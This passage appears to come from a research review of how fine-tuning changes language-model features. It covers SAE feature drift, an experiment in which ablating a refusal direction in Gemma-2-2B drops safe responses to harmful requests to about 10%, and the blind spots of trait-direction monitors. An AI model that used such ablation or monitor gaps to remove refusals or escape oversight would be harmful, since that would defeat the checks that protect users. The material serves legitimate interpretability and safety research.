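Galichin and colleagues trained autoencoders on base models and applied them to the chat versions of the same models. The base models' features still described the chat models' activations fairly well, with the unexplained share of the variance rising by 7 to 8 percentage points in most models. But on tokens where the two models' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, only 10% to 50% of the features active in either model were active in both. If each model had 100 active features, they would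 share between 18 and 67. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features activate and creates few new ones.

Only 13% to 17% of tokens fell below the 0.9 threshold, so a cosine distance averaged over all tokens would have made the change look small. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) reports the same contrast. Raw activations stayed closely aligned after fine-tuning, while sparse features aligned much less closely. Reinforcement learning also changes which features are active. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the overlap with the original model's features fell smoothly from 1 to 0.716, with the most drift in the last layers.

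Galichin and colleagues ran the causal test on the chat version of Gemma-2-2B. They computed a refusal direction by contrasting harmful and harmless instructions. They then selected the 64 features that responded most specifically to harmful instructions in the chat model and combined them to approximate that direction as closely as possible. As a control, they did the same with the 64 features that responded most specifically to harmful instructions in the base model. Only five features were in both groups.

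Removing a direction *r* of length 1 means replacing each activation *x* with $x - r\,(r^\top x)$. Removing the direction built from the chat model's features reduced the share of safe responses to harmful instructions from 100% to about 10%, as low as with the full refusal direction. Removing the control direction reduced it only to about 70%. Adding the chat direction made the model refuse about half of a set of harmless requests, while adding the control direction caused refusals less than 5% of the time.

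The features that had changed their activation pattern do influence refusal. The chat features had a greater effect than the control, but this may be because they approximated the refusal direction better, with a cosine similarity of 0.51 compared with 0.34, and not because of the drift itself. A fairer comparison would use two combinations with the same similarity. The chat features fully controlled refusal only when 32 or more were combined, at a similarity of at least 0.44, which the control never reached.

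The experiment also covers one behaviour, refusal, in one small model, and chat training is meant to add refusal. It doesn't show that drift in these features predicts how much refusal later fine-tuning will accidentally remove.

### Harms that nobody named in advance

The trait monitor tracks only seven directions, each of which someone had to name, in a layer with 4,096 neurons. If an edit shifted the average activation in a random direction, only about 0.2% of the squared length of the shift would fall within the space those seven directions span. The monitor could therefore miss a new kind of harm almost completely unless the harm also moved the model along one of the seven traits.

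The monitor must also be calibrated on examples of the harm, or something like it. When Nghiem and colleagues refitted it without the datasets of harmful medical, financial and professional advice, it missed only 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints. When they also removed the extreme-sports dataset, the last remaining one that reliably misaligned all the models, it missed 68.0%. The seven directions were the same in both cases, so the lack of dangerous examples was enough to make the monitor fail.

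Even a named trait may not yield a direction. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found traits for which the standard contrast failed in one model, although a vector from a related fine-tuned version could recover the direction. The paper leaves open whether its map of traits still holds after further fine-tuning. If the map changes, a shift along the original model's direction may no longer have the same meaning.

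*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted vectors from early training checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B and found that they still steered the finished chat model towards the same traits. This is some evidence that directions persist through training, which supports using fixed axes. However, other directions may also control a trait in the finished model, even if adding the original one still has an effect.

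*The Assistant Axis* (2026) defines a direction as the difference between a model's activations in its default role and its average activations when it plays other characters. Movement along this axis could reveal a change of character without anyone specifying which character to expect. However, the experiments are about drift during conversations, so they don't establish whether the axis detects the side effects of fine-tuning. MNEME doesn't use a predefined direction, but it was less accurate on emergent misalignment than on unlearning.

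A developer could also combine named directions with a total distance by subtracting the part of a shift that lies along those directions and measuring the remainder. An unusually large remainder would be a reason to run more behavioural tests, though not evidence of harm by itself.

### Use by a developer

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and safety tests, includes readings from probes for human emotions. The probes use 171 directions derived from stories that each depict one emotion. According to *Emotion Probes*, a third-party summary of the card, the readings on 450 questions about the model's own circumstances were less negative than those of earlier models.

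This compares one released model with others, whereas a test for collateral change would compare the same model before and after a particular edit. Whether the probes measure what their names suggest also needs checking against behaviour. On tasks that the models preferred, the readings correlated with arousal (between 0.35 and 0.43) but not consistently with pleasantness (between −0.14 and 0.22). Anthropic concluded that the probes were tracking engagement rather than positive feeling.

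Developers can still check for safety regressions between models by looking directly at the models' answers. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic reports that the models responded worse than their predecessors in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and that changes to the system prompt largely fixed the problem.
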